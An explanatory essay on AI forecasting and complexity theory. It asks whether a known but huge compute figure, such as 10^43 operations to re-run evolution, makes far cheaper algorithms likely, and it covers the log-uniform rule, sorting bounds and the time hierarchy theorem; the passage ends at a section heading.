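# Whether a known compute requirement implies that much cheaper algorithms likely exist

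## What does it mean to know how much compute a task needs?

A compute requirement is a figure for how much computation a task needs. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use such figures because computation is one of the few inputs to AI that people can count, price and extrapolate. Sometimes a forecaster has a figure that would be enough for a very ambitious task, such as producing an AI system as capable as a human being, but is so large that nobody could pay for it. The question is whether that figure implies that a method using a thousand times less computation, or even ten billion times less, probably exists.

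Forecasters care because advanced AI could arrive long before anyone can afford the known amount of compute if the most efficient possible method needs far less. In that case, legal limits on compute would also protect less than they seem to, since a developer could build the system that worried lawmakers while staying under the limit. The European Union's AI Act already uses training compute to trigger extra duties. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission must amend that number when, for instance, better algorithms outdate it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise regulators to use such a threshold to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day.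 They argue that using it to track a fixed level of capability gets harder every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

### Counting operations

Compute means the number of elementary operations that a computation performs. In AI the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as digits plus an exponent, the format computers use for fractions and very large quantities. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines the term slightly more broadly, to cover "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. A FLOP count is a total and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures hardware speed. A faster chip finishes the same computation sooner, but the compute stays the same.

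Compute totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* cites an estimate that the largest AI training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. That is one order of magnitude above the threshold in the AI Act. A method that did the same job with 10^23 FLOP would use three orders of magnitude less compute, or a thousandth as much.

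### One task, several costs

A task, which computer scientists call a problem, defines what counts as a right answer. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for finding such an answer, and a task usually has many algorithms.

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes 999,999 additions. But the numbers form 500,000 pairs that each sum to 1,000,001, such as 1 and 1,000,000 or 2 and 999,999. Pairing the numbers this way leads to the formula n(n+1)/2 for the sum from 1 to n. The formula gives the same total, 500,000,500,000, in three operations: add 1 to n, multiply by n, and divide by 2.

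The method compute is the compute that a particular algorithm uses on a task, which here is 999,999 operations for the slow method and 3 for the formula. The minimum compute is what the task would take with the algorithm that uses the least compute, whether or not anyone knows that algorithm. For this task it is at most 3 operations, so a person who knew only the slow method and concluded that the task "needs" 999,999 would be wrong by a factor of at least 333,333.

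Adding up a list of a million arbitrary numbers one by one also takes 999,999 additions, but no algorithm can do it in fewer operations. The total depends on every number in the list, and an operation that combines two numbers into one shortens the list by at most one, so reaching a single total takes at least 999,999 operations. Summing the numbers from 1 to a million needs at most 3, because those numbers follow a pattern that an algorithm can exploit, while arbitrary numbers need not follow any. Knowing only that a method takes 999,999 operations therefore doesn't show whether the task could be done in far fewer.

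A task also includes a standard of success, and a small change in that standard can greatly change how much compute the task needs. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Exact solutions exist for instances of up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, and removing a last fraction of a percent like that can take an enormous amount of computation. "Human-level AI" is a much vaguer standard than "shortest" or "within 0.0474% of the shortest", so any figure for the minimum compute it needs is equally vague.

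### Three meanings of "requirement"

A claim about how much compute a task requires may rest on a demonstration. Suppose a company trains a system with 10^26 FLOP and the system passes a test. That amount is an upper bound on the compute needed to pass the test, because the minimum can't be higher than an amount that has already worked. The bound is firm, but it applies only to what the system actually did.

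Other claims rest on a hypothetical requirement, the compute needed for a procedure that should work but is too large for anyone to run. The best-known example is the proposal to produce human-level intelligence by re-running evolution on computers. In a 2021 debate, people quoted a figure of 10^43 operations for this. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long dialogue against such forecasts, attributes the figure to an unnamed person on the internet around 2006, who had added up the computation of all the brains that lived before modern humans. The exponent is uncertain. Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact number, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists a median of 10^41 for the evolution estimate in a well-known report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

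Either way, the amount is far out of reach. 10^43 operations is seventeen orders of magnitude more than 10^26. Hardware that performs 10^26 operations in a hundred days would need roughly two million times the age of the universe to perform 10^43.

Nobody has re-run evolution, so nobody knows whether it would work. The simulated environment might lack something that mattered on Earth, or the simulation might need far more detail than the estimate allows for. A hypothetical compute requirement is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning that the minimum is probably no higher because a method would probably work with that much compute. The less confidence the procedure deserves, the softer the bound. A forecaster should leave some probability, perhaps 10%, that 10^43 operations would not be enough.

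Strictly speaking, only a lower bound is a requirement, because the task cannot be done with less compute. Establishing one takes a proof, like the argument about the million arbitrary numbers. This is much harder than establishing an upper bound, which takes only one working method, because the proof has to rule out every method that uses less compute, including those nobody has thought of.

The compute figures in AI forecasts describe how much compute some method has used or hypothetically would use, but the word "requirement" invites people to read them as lower bounds. The unnamed person in Yudkowsky's dialogue reads 10^43 this way and concludes that human-level AI is not coming any time soon. That follows only if no method uses far less compute than re-running evolution, which his calculation doesn't show. Yudkowsky instead objects that human engineers will use computation so differently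 from evolution that the comparison is worthless for forecasting. Defenders of biological estimates answered that the figure is still useful as a soft upper bound. They may be right, but an upper bound with no lower bound near it leaves an immense range of smaller amounts possible. Estimating how likely each amount is requires a further assumption, such as treating every order of magnitude in the range as equally likely.

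### Training, running and the size of the input

A modern AI model needs compute for training and for running. During training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Erben and colleagues define training compute as the computational resources used in this process, measured in FLOP. For the purposes of the AI Act, the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model after the main run. Running compute is what the finished model uses each time it does a piece of work.

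Biological estimates differ in the same way. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 forecast Yudkowsky also discusses, put the human brain at about 10^13 operations per second. This estimates the compute needed to run a mind that already exists. The figure of 10^43 operations for evolution estimates the compute needed to find one, so it belongs on the training side. Comparing the two directly makes no sense, and a forecaster who hears that a capability "takes" a certain amount of compute has to ask whether the speaker means training or running.

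Erben and colleagues point out that recent reasoning models gain some of their ability from extra computation when they answer, which has weakened the link between the compute used in the main training run and what a model can do. A developer might therefore reach a given capability by using less compute to train a model and more to run it. Whether this takes less compute overall depends on how often people use the model.

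Computer scientists usually describe how the compute an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input, n, rather than giving a single number. This is the algorithm's asymptotic complexity, and it leaves out constant factors. Suppose one algorithm takes n² operations and another takes 1,000,000 × n. The second has the better asymptotic complexity because n² grows faster. But with an input of a thousand items, the first takes a million operations and the second takes a billion. They take the same number at a million items, and at a billion items the second takes a thousandth as many as the first.

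Building an AI system takes a certain amount of compute at one particular problem size, constant factors included. The theorems that bear on whether an algorithm could use less are mostly about how compute grows with problem size, and many concern the worst possible input, which may be nothing like the inputs that occur in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises this objection to attempts to derive limits on AI from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A simple algorithm with a worse growth rate often beats a sophisticated one at realistic sizes. Careful programming and specialised hardware can bring gains of several orders of magnitude without changing the growth rate, though some of those gains are only in speed and don't reduce the number of operations. A theorem that rules out a better growth rate therefore does not rule out a method that uses a thousandth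 of the compute at the size that matters, and a new algorithm with a better growth rate may save nothing at that size.

### Existence, discovery and date

People who argue about algorithms that need less compute often conflate three claims: that such an algorithm exists, that people can find it, and that they will find it by a certain date.

Whether an algorithm that needs less compute exists is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The formula n(n+1)/2 gave the correct sum of the first n positive integers before anybody had written it down. But a claim that such an algorithm exists is worth arguing over only if it is limited to methods that start from what people have before anyone has done the task. Without that limit, the claim is too easy to satisfy. If a human-level AI system is possible, then so is a program that contains all of the system's parameters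 and prints them out, which takes almost no computation. Nobody could write that program without first finding the parameters some other way, presumably using much more compute.

Even then, a method can exist but remain out of reach, because discovering it may require mathematics that nobody develops or experiments that use as much compute as the method would save. The date of discovery is even more contingent, since it depends on how many people are looking, how much money they have, and when someone has the right idea.

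The claims do stand in a fixed order, which is easiest to see with costs. Write C_min for the minimum cost, C_find for the cost of the cheapest method that people could ever find, C_T for the cheapest that anyone will know at date T, and C_now for the cheapest that anyone knows today. Then

C_min ≤ C_find ≤ C_T ≤ C_now.

If a mathematician proves that C_min is at least 10^40, then no research programme will therefore ever find an algorithm that needs less. But a low C_min doesn't guarantee that anyone will find an algorithm that efficient. C_min could be 10^28 while the most efficient method known in 2050 still needs 10^41.

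A forecast needs a separate probability for each step. Suppose someone hears of the 10^43 figure for compute and becomes 80% confident that a method requiring 10^33 exists. They also think there is a 50% chance that people could find such a method if it exists, and a 50% chance that people would have it by 2050 if they could find it at all. The probability of having the method by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%.

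## Does one costly method make a cheaper one likely?

In the 2021 debate about Yudkowsky's dialogue, a critic of biological estimates didn't dispute the figure of 10^43 operations for re-running evolution, but asked what anyone could conclude from it. Even if re-running evolution would work, the critic saw no way to use that figure to predict when human-level AI will arrive or to get a typical estimate of the compute it needs.

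A defender of the figure answered with a general rule. If people can do a task with 10^43 FLOP but not with 10^23, and they know nothing else relevant, they should guess a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough. Under this rule, if a method that needs a very large amount of compute exists, one that needs a ten-billionth as much is about as likely as not to exist too. The critic was surprised that anyone would accept such a broad claim.

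### The log-uniform rule

Call the compute that the task needs C, and suppose it lies somewhere between a lower limit of 10^a FLOP and an upper limit of 10^b. There are b − a orders of magnitude between the limits. The log-uniform rule treats each of them as equally likely to contain C, so each gets a probability of 1/(b − a). An amount 10^k lies k − a orders of magnitude above the lower limit, and it is enough if C falls anywhere in that stretch. The chance of this is

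P(C ≤ 10^k) = (k − a)/(b − a).

With limits of 10^23 and 10^43, the chance that 10^33 is enough is 10/20, or 50%. The exponent at the 50% point is always halfway between the exponents of the two limits. The critic made the same point with ratios, saying that if the known method uses Y times as much compute as an amount that is too small, there is a 50% chance that √Y times that amount would be enough. Here Y is 10^20 and √Y is 10^10.

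The critic also noted that the rule gives four more orders of magnitude, from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, a 4/20 or 20% chance of being enough for human-level AI. The critic thought this far too high, while the defender accepted it as a first guess and thought it better than the estimates most communities were using. The largest training runs passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, covering three of those four orders of magnitude. The rule gave those three a 15% chance of being enough, so a failure to reach human-level AI with them would count only slightly against it.

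### Moving the limits

Suppose the estimate for re-running evolution had come out at 10^60 instead of 10^43. The critic asked what in the argument would change, and expected the answer to be nothing of importance. The defender replied that with 20 orders of magnitude between the present and the upper limit, each one gets 5%, while with 40 each gets 2.5%. A factor of two in a probability is a large change. (The 40 is a round number, since 10^60 is 37 orders of magnitude above 10^23.)

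The table works this out for both figures, and for 10^70, which the critic also mentioned. The lower limit is 10^23 throughout.

| Upper limit | Chance per order of magnitude | Chance that 10^27 is enough | Chance that 10^33 is enough | Even-odds amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^43 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 10^33 |
| 10^60 | 2.7% | 11% | 27% | 10^41.5 |
| 10^70 | 2.1% | 9% | 21% | 10^46.5 |

So under this rule, the upper limit matters a good deal, but the lower limit matters just as much, though participants in the debate discussed it far less. If the upper limit stays at 10^43, raising the lower limit to 10^30 reduces the chance that 10^33 operations are enough from 50% to 3/13, or 23%. Reducing the lower limit to a single operation (10^0) increases the chance to 33/43, or 77%.

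The figure of 10^23 was roughly the scale of the largest training runs of the time, which had not produced human-level AI. This is evidence about the methods people had tried, but it does not prove that every method needs more than that. A forecaster applying the rule to the minimum compute over all algorithms, known and unknown, would therefore have to start from a much lower limit, and would get a higher chance that 10^33 is enough.

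The defender wasn't worried about this, and thought the rule works for unknown numbers in general, such as the least compute that a particular method needs, the least that any method discovered in the next hundred years will need, or the mass of a random object in the universe. But the rule can't work for all of these if the limits stay the same. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method using 10^33 FLOP exists, and also a 50% chance that people will know one in a hundred years. The two chances can be equal only if any such method that exists is certain to be found by then, which nobody believes. With 10^23 as the lower limit, the 50% makes most sense as a guess about methods within people's reach, so the chance that a 10^33 FLOP method exists, found or not, should be higher than 50%.

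The upper limit of 10^43 operations is only a soft bound. One participant argued that forecasters should put at least 90% of their probability below it. To put much more than 10% above it, a forecaster would have to think that a giant technology company with 10^43 operations, billions of dollars and several years would still fail without a big new idea of the kind that comes along every 10 to 30 years. If 90% is right, every chance in the first row of the table shrinks by a tenth, so the 50% becomes 45% and the 20% becomes 18%.

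### Why orders of magnitude?

Treating every number of operations between the limits as equally likely instead would make a forecaster far too confident for someone who knows only the two limits. Nine tenths of the numbers up to 10^43 lie above 10^42, so the forecaster would be 90% sure that evolution came within a factor of ten of the least compute possible. They would put the chance that 10^33 is enough at about one in ten billion.

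Counting in orders of magnitude avoids this. It makes a tenfold saving as likely at the top of the range as at the bottom, which suits a quantity that people usually reduce by some factor. The answer also doesn't depend on the unit. Measuring compute in units of 10^20 FLOP lowers all the exponents by 20, but the chance that the middle amount is enough is still 50%.

Still, the defender conceded that the rule fails when the limits are far enough apart. Suppose people could do a task with 2^(2^100) operations but not with 2^(2^10). The log-uniform rule puts the even-odds amount at about 2^(2^99), because 2^99 is about halfway between the exponents 2^10 and 2^100. The defender would rather guess something like 2^(2^50), which is close to the 2^(2^55) that comes from taking logarithms twice and picking the middle. On limits like these, the log-uniform rule has the same defect as counting single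 operations, since it puts nearly all the probability near the upper limit.

How much does the choice of scale matter between 10^23 and 10^43? Taking logarithms twice, the chance that 10^33 is enough is

ln(33/23) / ln(43/23),

or 58%, against 50% under the log-uniform rule. The chance for 10^27 is 26%, against 20%. These are modest differences. But the double logarithm depends on the unit. Counted in units of 10^20 FLOP, the limits become 10^3 and 10^23, the middle amount becomes 10^13, and its chance of being enough jumps to 72% although nothing in the world has changed. That is a decent reason to take a single logarithm when the exponents are in the tens. It doesn't show that the real costs of algorithms spread evenly over orders of magnitude, which is a question about algorithms and not about scales.

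### A method nobody can afford

Someone could accept all of this and still think that 10^43 is too large to matter. Another participant had used a thought experiment to argue that it does matter. Suppose you have no idea whether human-level AI will take one year or a thousand, and you then learn that by a particular year a graduate student will be able to perform as much computation as all of evolution in a few hours for $1,000. In the participant's view, you should then expect human-level AI sooner. The critic replied that nobody has told us this or given a date for it.

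A rough calculation supports the critic on this. A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer built around a star to run on its light. One published estimate is that it would perform 1.12 × 10^36 operations per second, or a few times 10^43 in a year. Re-running evolution would therefore occupy a machine the size of a solar system for months. The participant who did the calculation granted that the figure may matter little to people who expect human-level AI long before anyone builds one.

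Another participant thought it was a mistake to grant this, and offered a different example in which all the world's governments ban AI experiments that use more than 10 times the compute of today's largest. People then expect human-level AI to take very long. Later, someone publishes a convincing proof that 100 times the compute would be enough to build it. People should now expect it sooner, even if they are certain that nobody will ever be allowed to use that much. If 100 times is enough, then 10 times may be enough too, or may become enough after a decade or so of further research.

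Suppose the lower limit is the compute used in today's largest experiment, and the upper limit before the proof was 20 orders of magnitude higher. Under the log-uniform rule, the chance that 10 times the compute of that experiment is enough was then 1/20, or 5%. The proof lowers the upper limit to two orders of magnitude above the lower limit, which raises the chance to 1/2.

The basic point does not depend on the rule. Whatever probabilities a forecaster starts with, learning that C is at most some amount B removes everything above B and scales up the rest:

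P(C ≤ c, given C ≤ B) = P(C ≤ c) / P(C ≤ B).

The chance that any smaller amount is enough goes up, unless it was zero. The more doubt there was about B, the more it goes up. A forecaster who had given only a 40% chance to 100 times being enough should multiply the chance for 10 times by 2.5. One who was already 95% sure should multiply it by only about 1.05.

This explains a good part of the disagreement over 10^43. Someone who suspected that human-level AI might be impossible, or might take 10^100 operations, learns a lot from a convincing argument that 10^43 would be enough. The critic never suspected either, and already expected people to find a better way to use their compute by the time they had enough to re-run evolution. The bound therefore ruled out almost nothing that the critic had considered plausible.

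The claim about timelines also depends on an assumption about discovery, in addition to the bound. A proof that 100 times is enough can shorten timelines because there is some chance that people will find a method that stays under the ban. Finding one looks easy in the example because researchers could study the method in the proof and experiment with versions only ten times smaller, but nobody can do anything like that with a re-run of evolution.

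### Savings of ten and savings of ten billion

The critic replied to the ban that a factor of ten makes the example too easy. Programmers often find that they can speed up an algorithm tenfold by improving the code or adjusting the method, so the fact that a method works with 100 times today's compute is evidence about whether 10 times is enough. Finding a factor of 10^10 this way would be "practically miraculous". Reductions that large usually come from a different class of algorithm, and the critic argued that the compute such an algorithm needs is not tied to the original figure. Knowing that evolution takes 10^43 operations is then no better evidence about whether some other method takes 10^30 than knowing that evolution takes 10^70 would be.

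The defender disagreed about the facts and thought savings like the one from 10^40 to 10^30 were routine. The faster algorithm often closely resembles the slower one. Even when the two are very different, the running time of one is often a useful guide to that of the other.

They may both be describing their own experience correctly. Suppose one algorithm takes n^4 operations on an input of size n, and an improved one takes n^3. The improvement saves a factor of a thousand on an input of a thousand items. On ten billion items, it reduces the number of operations from 10^40 to 10^30, a factor of ten billion. The defender was thinking of graph problems and other traditional computing problems, with inputs so large that the operation counts reach this range. Most programmers never run anything near that size, and at the sizes they do run, a better algorithm of the same kind might save a factor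 of a hundred.

This pattern would carry over to human-level AI if evolution needed so much compute because it used a method with a poor growth rate on an enormous problem. That is plausible for a process of blind variation and selection that ran for about a billion years, but there is no obvious n here that anyone could vary to check. The defender believed that the same pattern held in machine learning, but admitted to having much less data there and examples that were far less clear-cut.

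If the critic is right that large reductions in compute come only from different kinds of algorithm, a forecaster should not spread probability evenly between the limits. They might put 20% on C being within two orders of magnitude of 10^43, in case nothing fundamentally better than evolution exists, and 80% on some quite different algorithm whose compute requirement is unrelated to evolution's. If the estimate for evolution then moved from 10^43 to 10^60, the 20% would move with it and the 80% would stay where it was. This is a serious objection to the log-uniform rule, which uses the size of evolution's requirement to estimate how much less compute another method would need. But the forecaster still thinks that a method needing much less compute probably exists. The 80% is not far below the 90% that the rule, with limits of 10^23 and 10^43, gives to a reduction of more than a factor of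 100.

### Tasks with a known minimum

The critic also said that it was easy to think of simple tasks whose obvious method and true minimum are both known, and that these don't behave as the rule predicts. Sorting a list by comparing pairs of items is a standard example of a task with a proven minimum, and addition is another. Someone who knew only that adding a million arbitrary numbers requires between 1 and 999,999 operations would use the rule to estimate a 50% chance that a thousand are enough. The true chance is zero, since 999,999 is the proven minimum. For the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million, the same person would estimate only an 8% chance that three operations are enough, when in fact they are.

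The defender didn't see how any example could count against the claim, because the rule is for someone who has only two limits. Other evidence, such as a proof, will often improve the bet.

That is a fair answer, because a single case can't refute a 50% chance, but many cases could. To test the rule, one would collect many tasks for which people at some point knew only a compute-intensive method, set the limits as they would have set them then, and count how often the true minimum turned out to be below the halfway exponent. If it was below in about half the cases, the rule would be a good guide. If known methods usually turned out to be close to the minimum, the rule would greatly overestimate the chance of large savings. Neither side offered such a count. The critic had some examples in mind and the defender had a general impression of the field, and neither is enough to settle how often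 large savings exist.

The critic also tried a case from outside computing. Suppose a weak proof showed that people could travel to other stars using fuel with Y times the energy density of today's. Would there be a 50% chance that √Y times was enough? The defender said yes, because the rule is a good way of estimating numbers in general. That may be true for someone who knows no physics, but anyone who knows some can calculate the energy needed to bring a ship up to speed, and that calculation should replace the rule almost entirely. There is no comparable calculation for human-level AI, which is why the rule has any appeal there and why a forecast that relies on it has very little other support.

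### Methods unrelated to evolution

The critic's main objection was that evolution differs from the methods developers use. Neural networks, the trained systems of adjustable parameters behind modern AI, are not a simplified version of evolution. It is coherent to believe that they will stop improving with size before they reach human level. In that case, an upper limit on the compute needed to re-run evolution would not be an upper limit for neural networks. The critic therefore questioned why a forecast about neural networks should depend on whether evolution takes 10^43 operations or 10^60.

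The critic is right about neural networks alone, but the rule is about whichever method needs the least compute. If re-running evolution would work with 10^43 operations, then the minimum is at most 10^43, whether or not neural networks ever succeed. The critic had asked whether four more orders of magnitude of compute gave a 20% chance of success to a method "derived from evolutionary brute force", and thought the real chance was much lower because evolution is nowhere near powerful enough at that scale. The defender replied that nobody else had spoken of methods derived from evolution. The 20% covers every approach, and nearly all of it would have to come from approaches not derived from evolution.

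The two also disagreed about what a failure implies. The critic argued that if a network with 10^11 parameters falls short, one with 10^16 might well succeed, but if a network with 10^26 falls short, there is much less hope for one with 10^31. By then, the failure suggests that the whole approach doesn't work. The defender doubted this comparison. If some size below 10^40, say, were certain to work, and the log-uniform rule applied, success within the next five orders of magnitude would be more likely after the larger failure. After a failure at 10^11, 29 orders of magnitude would remain, and the next five would have a 17% chance of containing the answer. After a failure at 10^26, 14 would remain, and the next five would have a 36% chance. But failure makes success in the next few orders of magnitude more likely only when some larger size is guaranteed to work. An estimate for re-running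 evolution gives a soft guarantee of that kind for compute in general, but not for neural networks.

The defender did suggest one way the upper limit bears on neural networks. Plausible extrapolations of the compute neural networks would need for human-level AI already span much of the range up to 10^40. If the upper limit were far above 10^40, it would be easier to believe that the extrapolations are all too low. The limit therefore matters to the extent that a forecaster distrusts them.

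The choice of upper limit matters less to a forecaster who relies only partly on the log-uniform rule. Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident in an extrapolation that spreads the compute needed evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^26 to 10^36, and otherwise uses the log-uniform rule with limits of 10^23 and 10^43. The extrapolation gives 10^33 a 70% chance of being enough and the rule gives it 50%, so the forecaster's overall chance is 60%. Raising the rule's upper limit to 10^60 lowers the overall chance to about 48.5%. This drop of about 11.5 percentage points is half the drop for someone who relies on the rule alone. A forecaster with full confidence in the extrapolation would have no drop.

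A broader form of the objection is that evolution and human researchers search so differently that the compute one needs is no evidence of how much the other needs. The wider dispute over biological estimates is mainly about this issue. The rule assumes much less than those estimates do, since it uses evolution's compute only as an upper bound.

### What each side has conceded

The defender conceded that the log-uniform rule depends on the scale, that it's a starting guess, and that other evidence will often improve on it. The defender also doubted that anyone would forecast human-level AI from this consideration alone. So the 50% is a default for people who know only the task's two limits, and people who forecast AI know more than that.

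The critic conceded that the amount of compute a method needs is evidence about nearby amounts, so a proof that 100 times today's compute is enough would bear on whether 10 times is enough. The critic also agreed that the success of evolution shows intelligence is achievable, and that a method needing less compute is plausible. The critic accepted that moving the upper limit from 10^43 to 10^60 would make a meaningful difference if one spread probability evenly over the orders of magnitude.

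They disagreed about whether it is justified to spread it that way. The defender thought the compute one algorithm needs is often a useful guide to how much a very different one needs, even when the two amounts are ten orders of magnitude apart. The critic had "no intuition algorithmic complexity works anything like that".

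## What has been proved about whether faster algorithms exist?

Sorting by comparisons is a good first test of the log-uniform rule. The task is to put a list of items in order when you can learn about them only by picking two and seeing which is larger, as with unlabelled weights and a balance scale. Compute here means the number of comparisons.

The obvious way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes 499,999,500,000 comparisons for a million items. Merge sort takes at most 18,951,425. It treats the list as a million sorted lists of one item each and merges neighbouring lists in pairs, by repeatedly comparing the two front items and moving the smaller one across. Each round of merging takes fewer than a million comparisons, and after 20 rounds a single sorted list remains.

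### The minimum for sorting

A list of n different items can start out in n! orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k sequences of outcomes. If 2^k is smaller than n!, then two different starting orders must produce the same sequence. An algorithm has no way to tell them apart, so it rearranges both in the same way and gets at least one of them wrong. A correct algorithm therefore needs

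2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log2(n!).

Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting three items takes at least three comparisons. The same argument shows that sorting a million items takes at least 18,488,885. This bound covers comparison-based algorithms nobody has thought of, because the proof assumes nothing about how an algorithm chooses its comparisons. Merge sort is within about 2.5% of the bound. The true minimum may be slightly above the bound. For 13 items, for example, the bound is 33 comparisons, but researchers have proved that sorting them takes 34.

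Suppose someone knows only the obvious method and applies the log-uniform rule. A safe lower limit is 10^6 comparisons, since confirming that a million items are already in order takes 999,999. With an upper limit of 5 × 10^11, the even-odds amount is the square root of 10^6 × 5 × 10^11, or about 7 × 10^8. Merge sort easily achieves this, using a thirty-seventh as many comparisons.

Someone who knows merge sort and applies the same rule gets a median estimate of about 4.4 × 10^6 for the minimum, which is impossibly low. They would assign less than a 1% chance to the minimum being as high as it really is.

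Both people have the same task and the same lower limit, but one knows a naive method and the other an excellent one, and the rule gives both the same odds. The rule also can't keep being right, because every time somebody finds a faster method it gives even odds of another large reduction in compute, even when the known method has reached the minimum. A forecaster who applies the rule to re-running evolution therefore has to judge whether evolution is more like comparing every pair or more like merge sort. Nobody has tried to make a re-run of evolution efficient, which is some reason to think it is more like comparing every pair.

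The sorting bound also applies only to algorithms that sort by comparing items. Suppose the million items are six-digit numbers. Radix sort deals them into a thousand piles by their last three digits, gathers the piles in order, and then does the same with their first three digits. If it preserves the order within each pile, the list ends up sorted. This takes two million placements and no comparisons between items. Each placement takes several elementary operations, so the reduction in compute is smaller than it looks, but radix sort can be faster than comparison sorting in practice.

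The proof is still correct because it covers only algorithms that learn the order from comparisons. Unlabelled weights have no digits to read, so the bound always applies to them. But every lower bound depends on a list of permitted operations, and a method that uses other operations may need less compute than the bound.

### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some methods that need a lot of compute have no alternative that needs much less. In their time hierarchy theorem, compute is the number of steps taken by a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes.

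A program is text, so one program can take another's text as input. The proof uses this to define a program D, which works as follows on an input of length n.

1. D reads the input as the text of some program P, followed by any amount of filler.
2. D simulates P running on that same input, and gives up after n^3 steps of its own.
3. If P outputs "yes" in that time, D outputs "no". If P outputs "no", D outputs "yes". If D runs out of time, it outputs "no".

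The program D defines a problem, which is to work out what D outputs for a given input. Running D solves it in roughly n^3 steps, where n is the length of the input. Suppose another program, Q, solves it in n^2 steps. D can be given an input made up of the text of Q and a lot of filler. D then simulates Q on this input and outputs the opposite of what Q outputs. Simulating a program takes more steps than running it, but with enough filler, n^3 is so much larger than n^2 that D finishes the simulation in time. Q therefore gives the wrong answer on this input, so neither Q nor any other program that fast solves the problem.

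The same argument works for almost any time limit in place of n^3. A year later, Hennie and Stearns found a way to simulate programs with very little overhead, which extended the argument to programs that are only slightly faster. So some problems can be solved in n^3 steps but not in n^2.9, and some can be solved in 2^n steps but not in 1.9^n.

The theorem shows that some problems at every level of difficulty have no shortcut. This refutes the claim that a much faster method always exists when the known one needs a lot of compute, but not the claim that one usually does. The proof uses an artificial problem that nobody would want to solve, and it doesn't show how common problems without a shortcut are.

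### Most functions have no cheap circuit

In 1949, Claude Shannon had already proved a result about how common they are. It concerns Boolean functions, which take n yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. A circuit computes such a function with a network of gates, each of which combines two values with a simple operation such as AND, so the number of gates measures the compute. Each circuit handles only one input size, and the gate count excludes the work of finding the circuit. A lower bound on gates is therefore very strong, since it applies even to someone who is given the best circuit.

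Shannon's argument is that there are too few small circuits to compute most functions. A function with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible input combinations. It can assign "yes" or "no" to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Describing a gate in a 30,000-gate circuit takes 4 bits for its type, since there are 16 operations on two values, and at most 15 bits for each of its two sources. That is at most 34 bits per gate and 1,020,000 bits for the circuit, so there are at most 2^1,020,000 such circuits. Even if each one computed a different function, they would cover less than one function in 10^8,600.

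Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) recount in *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* that most functions of n inputs need about 2^n/n gates. For 150 inputs, that is about 10^43, the same as the estimate for re-running evolution. The crudest circuit, which stores the answer for every combination of inputs, needs at most about n × 2^n gates, or about 10^47 for 150 inputs. The best circuit for a typical function is therefore at most about 20,000 times smaller. Starting from the stored table, the log-uniform rule would give even odds that about 10^25 gates are enough, but for a function picked at random, that many would almost never be enough.

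But nobody picks tasks at random. A typical function of 150 inputs has no description much shorter than its full list of 10^45 answers, so nobody could write the task down. The tasks people care about have short descriptions, which makes them more like summing the whole numbers from 1 to a million than summing a million arbitrary numbers. A short description doesn't guarantee a fast method, though, because the program D in the time hierarchy theorem would fit on a page, yet no program can do the same task much faster.

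### Chess, Go and a problem in logic

Researchers have also proved that some fairly natural problems take exponential time. One is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in generalised chess, which is played on an n by n board with more pieces as the board grows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to convert any exponential-time computation into a chess position that White can win exactly when the computation's output is "yes". A fast way to judge positions would therefore give a fast way to do every exponential-time computation, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for draughts soon afterwards.

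The proof for chess works only if games can last exponentially many moves. A rule like the real fifty-move rule, which ends a game in a draw if too many moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, makes games too short for the proof to apply. Nobody has found a proof that works under such a rule.

These results show how compute must grow as the board grows, so they don't establish how much is needed for ordinary chess or 19 by 19 Go, where the board has a fixed size. Chess has around 5 × 10^44 legal positions, so a finite table could hold the right answer for all of them. Filling in that table would take an enormous amount of compute, but the theorem doesn't rule out a method that needs far less and works for 64 squares.

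Draughts shows how much room this can leave for faster algorithms. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had proved it a draw with perfect play, using about 10^14 calculations. They needed millions of times fewer calculations than there are positions, partly because they only had to settle the starting position. Playing a game well is easier than solving it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, although nobody had solved Go.

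A lower bound can sometimes apply at a fixed input size, though. *The Pattern Basis Approach to Circuit Complexity* (2016) mentions an exponential circuit bound from 1974 for a natural problem in logic. The problem, studied by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, is to decide whether statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, written in a simple formal language, are true. They proved that a circuit that does this for every statement of up to 610 characters needs at least 10^125 gates. No circuit can use fewer unless it is allowed to fail on some of the statements.

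### Theorems that guarantee a faster algorithm

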